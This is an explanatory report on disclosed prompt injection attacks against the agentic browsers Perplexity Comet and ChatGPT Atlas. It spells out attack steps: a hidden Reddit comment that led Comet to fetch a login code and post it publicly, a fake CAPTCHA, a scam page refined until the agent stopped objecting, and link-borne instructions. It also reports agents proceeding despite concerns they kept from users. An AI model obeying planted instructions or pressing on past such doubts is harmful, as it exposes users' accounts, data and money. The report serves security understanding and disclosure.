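# Prompt injection attacks disclosed against Perplexity Comet and ChatGPT Atlas

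## How Comet and Atlas work and what prompt injection is

Perplexity Comet and ChatGPT Atlas are agentic browsers, which are web browsers with a built-in AI that can open pages, click, type and complete tasks for the user. Perplexity, best known for its AI search engine, released Comet in July 2025, and OpenAI released Atlas that October. Over the rest of the year, security researchers showed that an outsider could steer these browsers by planting instructions in web pages, links, images, documents, emails and calendar invitations.

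A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, takes in text (the prompt) and writes a reply. Prompt injection is text that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions instead of the user's. In a plain chatbot, the damage is mostly a bad answer. An agentic browser also gives the model tools for opening pages, clicking and typing, and the model and tools together make up the agent. An attacker who steers the model can use those tools.

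### Comet

Perplexity built Comet on Chromium, the open-source engine under Google Chrome, and added its own search engine and a sidebar with an AI assistant, according to SiliconANGLE's *Perplexity introduces Comet browser with AI-powered automation tools* (2025). The browser had a limited release on 9 July 2025. Engadget's *Perplexity's Comet AI browser is now available for iPhones* (2026) puts the early price at $200 a month. Everyone else joined a waitlist. When the first attack on Comet became public in August 2025, the people exposed to it were subscribers and invited testers. On 2 October, Perplexity made the browser free to all, according to PYMNTS's *Perplexity Makes AI-Powered Browser Available to All at No Cost*, and anyone with a Mac or Windows computer could install it. An Android version followed on 20 November, according to Bloomberg Government's *Perplexity Debuts AI Browser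 on Mobile, Extending Google Rivalry* (2025), and an iPhone version in March 2026.

The assistant can summarise the page on screen and answer questions about it. Shrivastava writes in *Perplexity's Comet browser arrives on Apple iPad with multi-window feature* that it can also book hotels, send emails and complete purchases. Users can also connect it to services such as Gmail and Google Calendar through authorised links called connectors. A tester for IBM's *Comet* set up both in the month of the launch. Comet only sometimes found emails about an upcoming trip, but it sent the tester's husband a message that he could not have distinguished from one the tester had written. When the tester asked it to book a table for a meal with a friend, it emailed the wrong contact. No attacker was involved in that mistake, but it gives an idea of how much users were already entrusting to the assistant.

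Perplexity distinguishes an Assistant, which explains things, from an Agent, which carries out tasks. Both appear in the same sidebar. According to the AI Agent Index's *Comet* entry, part of a catalogue of AI agents on an MIT website, the browser window is tinted while the agent works, the sidebar lists its steps, and the user can stop it at any time. The entry reports that the agent never paused to ask for approval during the compilers' own use, though it may have done so in other cases. In practice, a user's main protection was therefore to watch what the agent did.

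### Atlas

OpenAI launched Atlas for macOS on 21 October 2025. It also announced versions for Windows, iPhone and Android but never shipped them. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) describes a browser that imports the user's bookmarks, saved passwords and history, and whose new-tab page has a single bar, called an omnibox, for both web addresses and questions to ChatGPT. An optional feature, browser memories, saves details from the sites a user visits and uses them in later conversations. Users can hide a site from ChatGPT with a switch in the address bar.

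Atlas had two ways of working with a page. The "Ask ChatGPT" sidebar read the page and responded with text, such as a summary, an explanation or a rewritten paragraph. In agent mode, ChatGPT acted in the browser for the user, opening tabs, following links and filling in forms. A user started agent mode with a button or by agreeing when ChatGPT offered to begin clicking. At launch, OpenAI offered agent mode only to paying Plus, Pro and Business users, as a preview.

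An instruction planted in a page that the sidebar reads can corrupt the answer, for instance by adding a false claim or a malicious link to a summary. In agent mode, the same instruction can trigger actions in the user's accounts.

OpenAI put limits on agent mode from the start. The agent could not run code in the browser, download files, install extensions, or reach other programs and files on the computer. On some sensitive sites, such as banks, it paused until the user was watching. The user could also run it in a logged-out mode, without access to existing accounts. In its launch post, OpenAI warned that hidden instructions in a web page or email could override the agent's intended behaviour, and that its safeguards would not stop every attack. Researchers added working examples of this known weakness.

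### Where the products stand at the end of 2026

Comet is still on the market under its own name. In September 2026, Cubbins (2026) reported in *Perplexity just gave paying Comet subscribers another huge reason* that Perplexity had moved the browser's core control feature, which clicks and types for users, behind credits for "Computer", its assistant for multi-step work. The move annoyed paying subscribers. An earlier Perplexity help page prices 100 credits at a dollar and a light task at about 15 to 70 credits. If the change is still in place, fewer people now run Comet with this feature. Perplexity is still developing the browser, and an October update brought the iPhone and iPad app to version 26.40 (Cubbins, 2026, *Perplexity updates Comet browser with optimization for iPhone Duo*).

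In the most recent news about Comet, two Californians filed a proposed privacy class action in San Francisco on 27 November 2026. CNA's *Perplexity AI's Comet browser snoops on users who shut off tracking feature* reports their central claim that Comet kept collecting the addresses of the pages they visited after they had switched that collection off. According to the complaint, extensions that Perplexity bundles with the browser send each page's full address to a Perplexity server even when nobody has opened the assistant. IBTimes UK's *Perplexity Sued for Allegedly Tracking Users' Website Visits* (2026) notes that no court has ruled on the allegations, and Perplexity had filed no answer by 30 November. The suit does not involve prompt injection, but both concern how information about a page gets from the browser to the vendor's servers.

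OpenAI shut down Atlas on 9 August 2026. In March, the *Wall Street Journal* had reported that OpenAI planned to combine Atlas, ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex into one desktop program, a plan summarised in MacRumors' *OpenAI 'Superapp' to Merge ChatGPT, Codex, and Atlas Browser* (2026). OpenAI announced the shutdown on 9 July, and its *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* gave users about thirty days to export their data. GeekWeek's *To już koniec ChatGPT Atlas. OpenAI wyjaśnia, co dalej z przeglądarką AI* (2026), a Polish report published after the shutdown, confirms that security updates stopped on 9 August and that Atlas had only run on macOS.

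Atlas's functions are now available in a browser inside the ChatGPT desktop app and in an extension for Chrome. Engadget's *OpenAI's browser isn't dead, it just moved to the ChatGPT app* (2026) describes this as a change of strategy rather than a retreat. On 15 October OpenAI expanded the extension. Entrevue's *ChatGPT takes control of your Chrome tabs and abandons its own browser* (2026) describes a Chat mode that reads open tabs and a Work mode that fills in forms, sends messages and downloads files, with site-by-site approval and lists of allowed and blocked sites. At launch, OpenAI had barred Atlas's agent from downloading files. Outsiders can no longer retest the attacks on Atlas itself, but the way of working that the attacks exploited is now available in Chrome, the most widely used browser, with more powers.

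### From a page to a prompt to an action

The outline below describes what happens in Comet when a user has an article open and clicks the assistant's button to summarise the page. Comet's code is closed, so the outline is based partly on how developers generally build such agents and partly on what Chaikin and Sahib, in *Agentic Browser Security*, worked out by testing Comet from outside. Chaikin and Sahib work for Brave, which makes a competing browser and was building its own agent. They found the first of the Comet flaws while comparing that agent with others.

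1. The browser collects text from the page.
2. Software joins this text to the user's request in a single prompt. The vendor's standing instructions go into the prompt too, along with a list of the tools that the model may use.
3. The model, which runs on the vendor's servers, receives the prompt and writes a reply.
4. Software inspects the reply. If it is ordinary prose, the sidebar displays it as the summary. If it has the form of a tool command, such as an order to open an address or click a button, the browser carries it out.
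5. After an action, the software adds the result, usually the content of the next page, to the prompt and sends everything to the model again. The loop runs until the model writes a final answer.

A summary request should end at step 4, with the model responding in prose. But if the model can use its tools while summarizing, nothing in this mechanism makes it stop there.

The attacker's sentence enters at step 1. On their own site, attackers can write it in white text on a white background or put it in an HTML comment, a note in the page's code that browsers don't display. On someone else's site, they can post it as a user, for example in a comment under a Reddit thread, which is how the first attack on Comet worked. The model can read white text that the user can't see because it receives the characters rather than the page as displayed. By step 2, the attacker's sentence and the user's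 request are part of the same text.

Step 5 gives attackers more opportunities, because every page or message the agent reads along the way also goes into the prompt. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) gives a hypothetical case in which a user asks the agent to go through unread emails and pick out the main points. One email, sent by an attacker, contains an instruction to forward tax documents to an outside address. The agent has to read that email to do its job, and if it follows the instruction, it sends the documents to that address.

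A language model can't reliably tell who wrote each part of its input, because the vendor's rules, the user's request and a stranger's comment on a web page all reach it as one sequence of text. Ordinary software keeps commands and data separate. If someone types a sentence into the address field of an order form, a properly written shop program stores the sentence and never runs it. Developers can put markers around the page text and train the model to treat everything between them as material to read, never as orders. This helps, but the markers are also part of the text, and the model's trained tendency to follow them is strong in most cases but weaker in some. An attacker can keep rewording an instruction until one version gets through.

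Filtering out everything that looks like an instruction would not work either, because recipes, application forms and emails from colleagues all contain instructions, and the user often wants the agent to act on them. OpenAI advises against telling the agent to review the inbox and do whatever is needed, because such a broad request makes it easier for hidden text to influence what the agent does.

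Chaikin and Sahib found that Comet passed page content to the model without distinguishing it from the user's request. Perplexity could fix that, but the model's output could still be unsafe. Chaikin and Sahib recommend clearly separating the two, but add that once a model has received both the request and the untrusted page, the browser must treat the model's output as potentially unsafe. OpenAI similarly concedes that the nature of prompt injection makes "deterministic security guarantees challenging". A vendor can fix a particular attack, sometimes within days, and still be unable to promise that a differently worded one will fail.

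### Direct and indirect prompt injection

In direct prompt injection, the hostile text is in the user's prompt. The attacker is usually the user, who is trying to get a chatbot to break its developer's rules. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker has placed the text in content that the model reads during a task, such as a web page, a PDF or an email. The victim is then the user, who has typed nothing unusual.

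Most attacks on Comet and Atlas are indirect. A few are neither clearly direct nor clearly indirect, because the user is the victim but the browser receives the attacker's text as the user's own request. This happens when the user clicks a link or pastes a string into the omnibox that contains the attacker's text. Marking page content as untrusted doesn't stop these attacks, because the text doesn't arrive as page content.

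### Web security terms used in the cases

Browsers have enforced the same-origin policy for decades. It prevents a script from one origin from reading the content of another. An origin is the combination of a site's protocol, host name and port (roughly, a website), so a script on a forum can't read the email open in the next tab. Chaikin and Sahib call the policy "effectively useless" against an agent that follows planted instructions. The policy still restrains scripts, but the agent isn't a script on the forum's page. It opens the mailbox as the user would, reads it, and can type what it has read into another site.

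A logged-in session is the period during which a site treats a browser as belonging to a particular user. After a login, the site gives the browser a cookie, a small file that the browser sends back with each request, and the site treats any request carrying that cookie as the user's. An agent working in the user's browser can therefore use all of these sessions without a password. Because cookies give this access, OpenAI told departing Atlas users to treat exported cookie and session files as sensitive data. Atlas's logged-out mode cut the agent off from these sessions, but it also prevented the agent from doing most of the tasks people want an agent for.

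Coordinated disclosure is the practice of reporting a flaw privately to the vendor and publishing it only after a fix or an agreed delay. The vendor gets time to fix the flaw, and the prospect of publication gives it a reason to hurry. Brave followed this practice with Perplexity and gave it a week's notice before publishing. Rerunning the attack after a fix is a weaker test for prompt injection than for an ordinary software bug, because a failed rerun shows only that one wording no longer works. Brave had to add a note to its published report saying that Perplexity had not fully fixed the flaw.

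## Comet: a hidden Reddit comment that took over an account

On 20 August 2025, six weeks after Comet's release, Brave published an attack in which one click on the summary button gave an attacker the information needed to log in to the user's Perplexity account. The attacker only had to post a comment in a Reddit thread that a Comet user might ask the assistant to summarise, without running a website or contacting the victim. Chaikin and Sahib released a video of the attack and a written description of each step.

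### From the comment to the login code

The comment contained instructions behind a spoiler tag, which Reddit users normally put around things like the ending of a film. Reddit covers the tagged text until a reader clicks on it, but the text is still in the page, and Comet collected it with the rest of the thread. Anyone with an account can use a spoiler tag, and it looks ordinary.

The user opened the thread and clicked "Summarize the current webpage". Everything after that click happened without further input.

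The instructions sent the agent to the user's account page on Perplexity's website, where it found the account's email address. This only worked if the user was logged in to Perplexity, as someone using Comet's assistant usually would be. The attacker couldn't know who would open the thread, so the agent had to look up the address.

The agent then entered the address on Perplexity's login page. Perplexity responds by emailing a one-time password (OTP), a short code that permits a single login. Anyone with the address and a fresh code can get into the account.

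The user was already logged in, however, and a site normally doesn't show a login form to someone with an active session. Brave's researchers got around this by adding a full stop to the domain name in their instructions, making it "perplexity.ai." instead of "perplexity.ai". A domain name may end in a full stop, which marks it as complete, and both versions normally lead to the same server. But to protect users, browsers compare names exactly when deciding which cookies to send, so the browser didn't send the cookie from the user's existing login. The request therefore looked like it came from someone who was logged out, and the agent could ask for a new code.

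The agent then opened Gmail, where the user was also logged in, and read the message containing the code. If the user had kept their email in another browser or a separate app, the agent would have reached Google's login page and the attack would have ended there. Because the agent used the Gmail website rather than a connector, users who read their email in Comet were exposed even if they had never linked Gmail to Perplexity.

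Finally, the agent returned to Reddit and replied to the attacker's comment with the email address and the code. Reddit requires an account to comment, so the user had to be logged in there too, and the agent needed tools to type and submit a reply.

The agent also needed the address and the code when it opened the reply box. Both were still in its prompt, because what it reads on one page stays there when it moves to the next, in a running record that *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026) calls the interaction history. In an ordinary browser, the user would have had to copy the code from Gmail to Reddit.

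The attacker could then read the reply and log in. They would have had to act quickly, since one-time codes usually expire within minutes and everyone else in the thread could see the reply. The victim could also have noticed a strange comment under their own name, or watched the agent's steps in the sidebar and stopped it. But someone who has asked for a summary has little reason to expect that they will need to intervene. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent asks for approval before sensitive operations, according to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026). In Brave's attack, Comet requested a login code, opened a mailbox and posted in public without asking the user.

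### What would have broken the chain

Harvey (2025), in *This ‘Lethal Trifecta’ Can Trick AI Browsers Into Stealing Your Data*, applied to the case the security term "lethal trifecta", which means the combination of untrusted content, private data and a way to send data out. In Brave's attack, the Reddit comment was the untrusted content, the account page and mailbox held the private data, and the reply form was the way to send it out. If the agent had lacked any one of these while summarising, the attacker would have gained nothing.

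Of the three, the agent's ability to send data out is probably the hardest to remove. Blocking it from posting comments would have stopped this attack, but an agent that can open web addresses can also put stolen text into an address on the attacker's server. The security firm Trail of Bits had already used that method on Comet in April 2025, during an audit that Perplexity commissioned before the launch. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) reports that a request to summarise a hostile page was enough to get a user's emails out of Gmail. Perplexity's security lead, Kyle Polley, says there that the audit helped the company find and close these gaps before launch.

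Brave reported its own attack sixteen days after Comet's launch. Like the attacks in the audit, it began with a request for a summary and reached into Gmail. Perplexity may well have stopped those exact attacks, but a page could still redirect the agent during a summary, a danger the company had known about for about three months.

### The exchange between Brave and Perplexity

Chaikin and Sahib give these dates:

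- **25 July 2025:** Brave discovers the flaw and reports it to Perplexity.
- **27 July:** Perplexity acknowledges the report and introduces a first fix.
- **28 July:** Brave tests again, finds the fix incomplete and sends more details.
- **11 August:** Brave gives Perplexity a week's notice of publication.
- **13 August:** Brave runs a final test, and the flaw appears to be gone.
- **20 August:** Brave publishes.

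Perplexity had a fix in place two days after the report. The timeline then has no entries for two weeks. The attack first seemed to fail in Brave's next test, two days after the notice of publication. The notice may have sped up the repair, but Brave doesn't say when Perplexity made the second change, and the company may have finished it before the notice.

After publishing, Brave tested again and added an update to its post, saying that Perplexity "still hasn't fully mitigated the kind of attack described here" and that Brave had reported the problem again. The update is undated, but it must have appeared within five days of the post. On 25 August, Malwarebytes' *AI browsers could leave users penniless* (2025) reported that Perplexity had tried twice to fix the flaw without fully succeeding. The same day, the software developer Simon Willison wrote on his blog that the fixes had been defeated.

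Brave didn't publish the version of the attack that got through. That was sensible while the vulnerability was open, but outsiders can't tell whether the researchers only had to change a few words or had to find a new approach. Willison didn't expect a lasting fix in either case. Brave had advised Perplexity to separate the user's instructions from the page's text, and he replied that in nearly three years of attempts nobody had found a convincing way to make a model maintain that separation.

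Some press coverage gets the timeline wrong. Thurrott's *Brave Discovers Security Vulnerability in Perplexity Comet* reports that Perplexity fixed the flaw and dates a "more complete fix" to 28 July, the day Brave found the first fix incomplete. SQ Magazine's *Comet browser security flaw exposed user data* and Digital Watch's *Brave uncovers vulnerability in Perplexity’s Comet that risked sensitive user data* date Brave's first report to 11 August, which would have given Perplexity nine days before publication instead of the actual twenty-six.

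### Perplexity's answer and the state of the fix

Jesse Dwyer, Perplexity's head of communications, told CNET that "this vulnerability is fixed", according to SQ Magazine. He added that Perplexity had a "pretty robust bounty program", which pays outsiders who report flaws, and that it had worked directly with Brave to identify and repair this one.

This conflicts with Brave's account in two places. Brave says its own researchers discovered the flaw and reported it to Perplexity, though the two companies did work together afterwards, with Brave retesting the fixes and sending comments. The more important conflict is over the repair, which Brave's update describes as only partial.

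Both statements could be true if they refer to different things. Dwyer spoke of "this vulnerability", which could mean the attack in Brave's video, and Brave thought on 13 August that that attack had stopped working. The update is about "the kind of attack". If Perplexity had blocked the original comment but a reworded one still worked, a spokesman could call the flaw fixed while a researcher called it open. The difference would have mattered little to users, because an attacker could use the reworded comment. It's also unclear whether Dwyer had seen the update when he spoke, because the reports don't date his statement.

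The Decoder's *Brave discovers a security flaw in Perplexity’s Comet browser* reports that Perplexity had issued updates but that Brave said the problem was not fully resolved. Later sources don't settle whether it was. PPC Land's *Comet browser faces multiple security vulnerabilities from prompt injection* repeats Dwyer's statement but notes that Perplexity did not publish a list of which problems it had dealt with and which remained. It also quotes a 22 October 2025 post by Perplexity's security team that calls malicious prompt injection "an unsolved problem across the industry". By then, Brave had published a second round of findings about Comet.

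In June 2026, Brave's original post still carried the update, with no later note that Perplexity had fixed the flaw. Sahib looks back on the disclosure in *Prompt injections in agentic browsers*, a page on his own website, but doesn't mention a fix either. The claim that the flaw is fixed therefore rests on Perplexity's word and on a test that Brave later qualified. Perplexity has very likely blocked the comment in the video, which has been public since August 2025, but no published retest shows whether a new comment could still make Comet do the same things.

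In April 2026, University of Washington researchers presented a study of seven agentic browsers in which they looked for ways around the same-origin policy. Their attack used a malicious page embedded in a harmless one, much as an advertisement is embedded in a news article. When the user asks for a summary of the harmless page, hidden instructions in the malicious page direct the agent to include that page's content too and to enter the whole summary into a form the attacker controls. The attack worked against Atlas. In Comet, the researchers found the conditions for similar attacks but didn't demonstrate one.

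Brave's attack sent the agent from site to site and involved no embedded pages, so the study is not a retest of it. But the study suggests that eight months after Brave's disclosure, Comet could still mix up text from one site with data from another when summarising. The researchers submitted their work to Perplexity, which declined the report.

### What Brave showed and what it inferred

In Brave's demonstration, the hijacked Comet agent read a private page in the user's Perplexity account, read an email in their Gmail and posted on Reddit under their name. The attacker could then log in to one of these accounts, the Perplexity account. Tom's Hardware's *Perplexity's AI-powered Comet browser leaves users vulnerable to phishing scams* describes the harm the same way. The attacker did not obtain the Gmail password or a Gmail session, and would have had to plant another instruction to read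 the mailbox again.

Chaikin and Sahib don't describe what an intruder would find in a Perplexity account. The intruder could presumably read the owner's past questions, which can be revealing. If the owner had set up connectors, the intruder might also be able to ask the assistant about the linked mailbox or calendar, but Brave's demonstration stops before that point.

The demonstration also comes without a success rate. A language model can respond differently to the same text each time, so the video shows that the attack can work but not how often. Even a one-in-ten success rate might be enough for an attacker who posts in a busy thread. Chaikin and Sahib report no case of anyone using the attack outside their own test.

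They claim more broadly that an agent with the user's privileges has "potential access" to bank accounts, corporate systems, private emails and cloud storage. They infer this from the agent's use of open sessions, and the Gmail step didn't rely on anything specific to Gmail. The inference is strong for websites that keep people logged in for weeks, such as cloud storage. It is also strong for services that email login codes or password-reset links, because the agent has already requested a code and fetched it from the mailbox.

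The attack is less certain to work on a bank account. Many banks end a session after a few idle minutes, and many ask the customer to approve transfers on a phone, which an agent in a desktop browser can't reach. During an open session, an agent might be able to read a balance but not move money. Brave's demonstration didn't include a bank.

Others have reported the bank scenario as if Brave had carried it out, though its working demonstration involved email. *Building Browser Agents* (2025), a research paper, lists "accessing banking portals" among the things that Brave's instructions caused Comet to do. Digital Watch describes scenarios in which attackers gained access to banking data. The headline of Tangermann's *Using an AI Browser Lets Hackers Drain Your Bank Account*, which closely follows a remark by a user on X, attributes the theft to just seeing a public Reddit post. In Brave's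 attack, the user also had to ask for a summary. Brave's October follow-up, which Willison quotes, said only that summarising a Reddit post "could" let an attacker steal money or private data from someone who was signed in to a bank or an email provider.

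## Comet: a fake shop, a bank phishing email and a false CAPTCHA

On 20 August 2025, the day Brave published its Reddit attack, Nati Tal and Shaked Chen of the Israeli security company Guardio published three tests in which Comet fell for online fraud. One test used a fake shop and another used a phishing email, which imitates a trusted organisation to get someone's password or money. Criminals have used both on people for years, and neither test involved hidden instructions. Only the remaining test, a false CAPTCHA, was a prompt injection.

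### The fake shop

For Guardio's *Scamlexity*, Tal and Chen built a copy of Walmart's online shop with one prompt on Lovable, a service that generates websites from written descriptions. The shop had product listings and a working checkout, but a careful shopper might have noticed the wrong web address and the logo, which Engadget's *AI browsers may be the best thing that ever happened to scammers* calls "obviously wonky".

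The researchers opened the shop in Comet themselves, as a customer might after following a misleading advert or search result, and typed "Buy me an Apple Watch." The agent read the page's code, found the watch and put it in the cart. It then filled in the address and card details saved in the browser and placed the order without asking for confirmation.

This happened only in some runs. In others, Comet refused because something about the site seemed wrong, or stopped at the checkout and left the payment to the user. Guardio doesn't report the number of runs or how many ended each way.

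Guardio's researchers may also have given Comet more detailed instructions than their report suggests. According to Moonlock's *AI browsers are clueless about phishing and scams, study finds* (2025), which shows stills from Guardio's video, they told Comet to complete all the forms and the checkout. If so, they had already approved the step that Guardio blames Comet for taking on its own.

A fake shop can easily collect saved card details. Browsers generally offer a saved password only on the site where the user saved it, but they offer saved addresses and cards on any checkout form. Someone shopping by hand has to decide whether to accept that offer, but in this test the agent made the decision. Google Safe Browsing, which is built into Comet and warns people about known dangerous sites, gave no warning. This is unsurprising, because the researchers had only just made the shop.

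### The bank email

In the email test, the researchers posed as an investment manager at the bank Wells Fargo and wrote from a new ProtonMail account. The email linked to a real phishing page that had been online for several days, but Safe Browsing still didn't flag it. Perlov and Warburg (2025), in *LayerX Finds that Perplexity’s Comet Browser is Up To 85% More Vulnerable*, report that Comet stopped only 7 of 100 such phishing pages.

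Comet listed the email as a to-do item from the bank and followed the link without checking the address. On the fake login page, it prompted the user for their login details and helped fill in the form.

Guardio and Moonlock both describe Comet asking the user for the login details before entering them, so the user could still check the page's address and refuse. But they had less reason than usual to check, because they had never seen the ProtonMail address and an assistant they trusted had brought them to the page. In Guardio's words, Comet "effectively vouched for the phishing page". Some coverage goes further than this account. iTnews reports in *AI browsers fall for scams and phishing, security researchers say* that Comet filled in the credentials automatically, and Engadget writes that it "blithely dumped" a username and password into the page.

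### Why separating instructions from content would not have helped

Comet would still have bought the watch in the shop test if Perplexity had completely fixed the flaw behind Brave's attack, so that the agent followed only the user's instructions. The user had told it to buy the watch, and the page contained only product names, prices and buttons, like any shop. The agent's mistake was to treat the fake shop as Walmart's.

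The phishing email is a slightly less clear case because it contained a request to the reader. But the request was open, as in many honest emails, and finding such requests is part of what people want from an assistant that handles their inbox. Even an agent that understood that the sender claimed to be the bank would have had to decide whether that was true.

AI agents that fall for a scam website can often recognise it as a scam when asked. *ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt 363 scam websites as safe local copies and gave agents running on six models ordinary tasks on them. The sites contained no injected instructions. Depending on the model, the agents completed the payment, login or other harmful step on 11 to 35 per cent of the sites. When instead asked whether a site was a scam, the agents recognised 97 per cent of the scams, and 95 per cent of those that had previously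 deceived them.

In 45 per cent of the failures, the agent named a specific risk before going ahead. One agent noted that a site required a 200-rouble payment before releasing a 100-rouble withdrawal, then paid it. Agents that went ahead despite a concern usually cited the user's request, treating an instruction to complete a task as permission to accept whatever terms the site imposed.

These were research agents, not Comet, and Wu and colleagues made sure a warning sign appeared on screen before the harmful step. The percentages can't replace the counts that Guardio left out, but they do show that agents can fail this way without any injection, and that models released a year after Guardio's tests still do.

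The evidence on passwords is more mixed. Wu and colleagues' agents went along with 28 per cent of scams designed to get a payment but only 2 per cent of those designed to get credentials, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet. 1Password, which sells a password manager, got much worse results in its own tests of eight models. According to Help Net Security's *1Password open sources a benchmark to stop AI agents from leaking credentials* (2026), the company gave each model an inbox, a password vault and routine office work. Every model made critical errors in every run, and 1Password says they retrieved real passwords and entered them on fake login pages. Some of these models were older, and the traps came through email and other office material, as in Guardio's bank test, whereas Wu and colleagues' agents started on the scam site. An agent that reaches a login page through a plausible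 work email may have more reason to think the page is legitimate.

A short warning helped in both studies. Wu and colleagues added one sentence to the user's request, saying that some websites may be scams. In the three models they tested this way, the deception rate fell by 24 percentage points, and the completion rate for tasks on honest websites fell by 3 points. The models 1Password tested all improved after reading a short security guide, and several made no critical errors. A vendor could put similar text in a model's standing instructions without retraining it.

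### PromptFix

A CAPTCHA is a small test, often a checkbox, that websites use to keep automated programs out. According to Guardio, an agent that encounters one should stop and ask the user to solve it. Criminals were already using fake CAPTCHAs to trick people into running malicious code on their own computers, a technique called ClickFix. Guardio adapted it for agents and called its version PromptFix.

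In the test, the user received a message that seemed to come from their doctor's office, with a link to recent blood test results, and asked Comet to deal with it. The link led to a page with a checkbox. Hidden text on the page told the agent that this was a special CAPTCHA it was allowed to solve for the user by pressing a button. The button was also visible only to the model, according to CTech's *The new fraud frontier*. Comet pressed it, and a harmless file downloaded to the computer.

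The hidden text in this indirect prompt injection gave the agent false information that made pressing the button look like the way to reach the test results. It didn't tell the agent to abandon its task or ignore its rules. Guardio compares this to social engineering, the manipulation of people into giving up information or access. Separating instructions from content is less useful as a defence against this approach, because an agent that treats a page purely as information can refuse an order in it and still believe a false statement.

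Guardio argues that the file Comet downloaded could just as easily have been malware. That is true, but a downloaded program usually does nothing until someone opens it, and Guardio doesn't claim that Comet opened the file. Guardio also says the technique could make an agent send emails or share files from cloud storage, but describes no test of either. Moonlock reports that a hidden instruction to send out the user's credentials was enough to fool Comet, but Guardio mentions such instructions only as an example of common attacks.

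Guardio told The Hacker News that PromptFix also worked on ChatGPT's agent mode, which OpenAI had released in July 2025, before Atlas. The agent pressed the button, but the file downloaded to the virtual machine the agent ran in, a simulated computer separate from the user's own.

### The missing counts and Perplexity's response

Guardio's shop test shows that Comet could give a card number to an obviously fake shop, but Guardio gives no counts, so it's unclear how often this happened. The Hacker News reports that Comet stopped "only" occasionally, which suggests that it usually completed the purchase. Guardio's wording doesn't establish whether it usually did. For the email and the CAPTCHA, Guardio describes one outcome each and doesn't mention repeated runs.

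iTnews tried shopping with Comet itself. The agent filled a cart but would not check out with payment details and personal information. Its article says that Comet limits shopping automation for privacy and security reasons and refuses to complete purchases by itself. In that case, Guardio's completed purchases were failures of an existing safeguard, and iTnews happened to see it work. That fits Guardio's own report that Comet sometimes left the payment to the user.

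Guardio also sells a browser extension that catches scams. It boasts in the report that its detection engine "eats them for breakfast", and the remedies it recommends, such as phishing detection and checks on web addresses, are close to its own business. This is a reason to suspect that it featured Comet's worst runs, though it disclosed that others went better. The remedies are sensible, but a check on an address's reputation would probably have missed the new shop, as Safe Browsing did. A check that compares the address with the brand on the page would have had a better chance of catching it.

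Perplexity doesn't appear to have responded publicly to Guardio. iTnews asked the company for comment but published none, and Tom's Hardware's coverage of the tests included no reply from Perplexity. The company's claim of a fix applied only to Brave's attack. Guardio's shop and email tests revealed no comparable flaw to fix, because the agent had misjudged a website.

On 31 October 2025, Amazon (2025) sent Perplexity a cease-and-desist letter over Comet's shopping on its site. Amazon cited the Tom's Hardware article on Brave's and Guardio's tests as evidence that the browser was vulnerable to phishing and scams. It was relying on press coverage and had a commercial interest in keeping a rival's shopping agent off its site.

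In the months after Guardio's tests, Perplexity updated the assistant to ask permission before logging in or making a purchase, according to The Hans India's *Perplexity’s Comet Assistant Gets Major Upgrade With More Transparency, Control and Safety*. This would have given the user in the shop test a chance to stop the order, but someone who has just asked for a watch will probably agree to buy it unless the permission request draws attention to the web address. The update also made Comet show more of its reasoning, according to ICAI's *Perplexity Introduces Enhanced Controls and Safeguards for Comet Assistant*.

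### The follow-up of March 2026

In March 2026, Guardio used Comet's reasoning to attack it. For *AgenticBlabbering*, its researchers recorded the traffic between their copy of Comet and Perplexity's servers. The traffic contained much more than the sidebar showed, including what the agent saw on a page, what it planned to do next and what it found suspicious. They also noticed that anyone with the full link could open Comet's stored screenshots without logging in. Those screenshots could include an inbox or an invoice.

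Guardio then used software to improve a scam automatically. The software showed Comet a phishing page, collected the agent's reasoning and passed it to a second AI, which rewrote the page to address the problems Comet had flagged. The software put the new version online and repeated the test with the same user request until Comet stopped flagging problems.

The scam was a fake refund. The user told Comet that they may have accidentally signed up with a pet shop, and asked it to log in to their account and submit a refund form. Guardio made the first page deliberately bad to provoke a clear rejection, and Comet warned that it looked like phishing. Its warning about the second version was calmer and more specific. On the third, Comet examined the page's structure as well as a screenshot and still listed several concerns. On the fourth, it entered the login details and reported submitting a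 refund form that did not exist. The whole process took less than four minutes.

Comet's reasoning showed the attacker why a page had failed, which a bare refusal would not have done. The second AI could then revise the page to address each objection. An attacker can do this beforehand with their own copy of the browser, so a victim would see only the finished page and none of the warnings about earlier versions.

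Guardio advises that an agent should stop without explaining exactly why. This would slow attackers down, though they could still learn by trial and error. It would also take away information that users need to supervise the agent, which is why Perplexity showed more of it. A vendor could compromise by giving the user a short warning and keeping the detailed reasoning on its own servers. That reasoning helps the vendor spot failures. In 164 of 220 cases where Wu and colleagues' agents went ahead despite a specific concern, the concern appeared in the agent's reasoning but in none of its messages.

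The Hacker News (2026) reports that Guardio fed the recorded traffic into a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of models that train against each other, but Guardio calls its method "GAN-style". Only the page changed between rounds, and Comet did not learn from earlier attempts.

Guardio claims that a page that fools Comet once "works on everyone" who uses the same agent. This is more plausible than it would be for human victims, because the agent's users share the same model. But Guardio describes only one successful run, with one scam, and doesn't report showing the finished page to Comet again. In its earlier shop test, the same site had produced different results.

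The follow-up is also weak evidence on whether Comet had improved since 2025. Comet warned about three versions of the refund page, whereas it had followed the bank email to a live phishing page without warning the user. But Guardio designed the first refund page to look suspicious, while criminals designed the bank page to fool people. Guardio doesn't mention whether Comet asked permission before the final login. The user had already told Comet to log in, so a permission prompt might not have changed the outcome.

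## Comet: links that carry instructions to the assistant

In October and November 2025, two other security companies published attacks on Comet that put the instruction in the address of a link. Brave's Reddit attack and Guardio's false CAPTCHA had put it in the text of a web page. In LayerX's CometJacking, a single click on the link was enough to send the user's data to the attacker. In Cato Networks' HashJack, the link opened a genuine website, and the attack took effect only when the user asked the assistant a question there.

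### CometJacking: a link with the question filled in

Search engines put the user's search terms in the address of the results page, so people can save or share a search as a link. Perplexity's links could similarly contain a question, which the assistant answered when someone opened the link. An ordinary search link from a stranger can only make the recipient look something up, but Comet's assistant might also have access to the recipient's email and calendar. *Is Perplexity Comet Safe?* (Gispan, 2025) describes how LayerX, an Israeli security company, used such a link to steal data.

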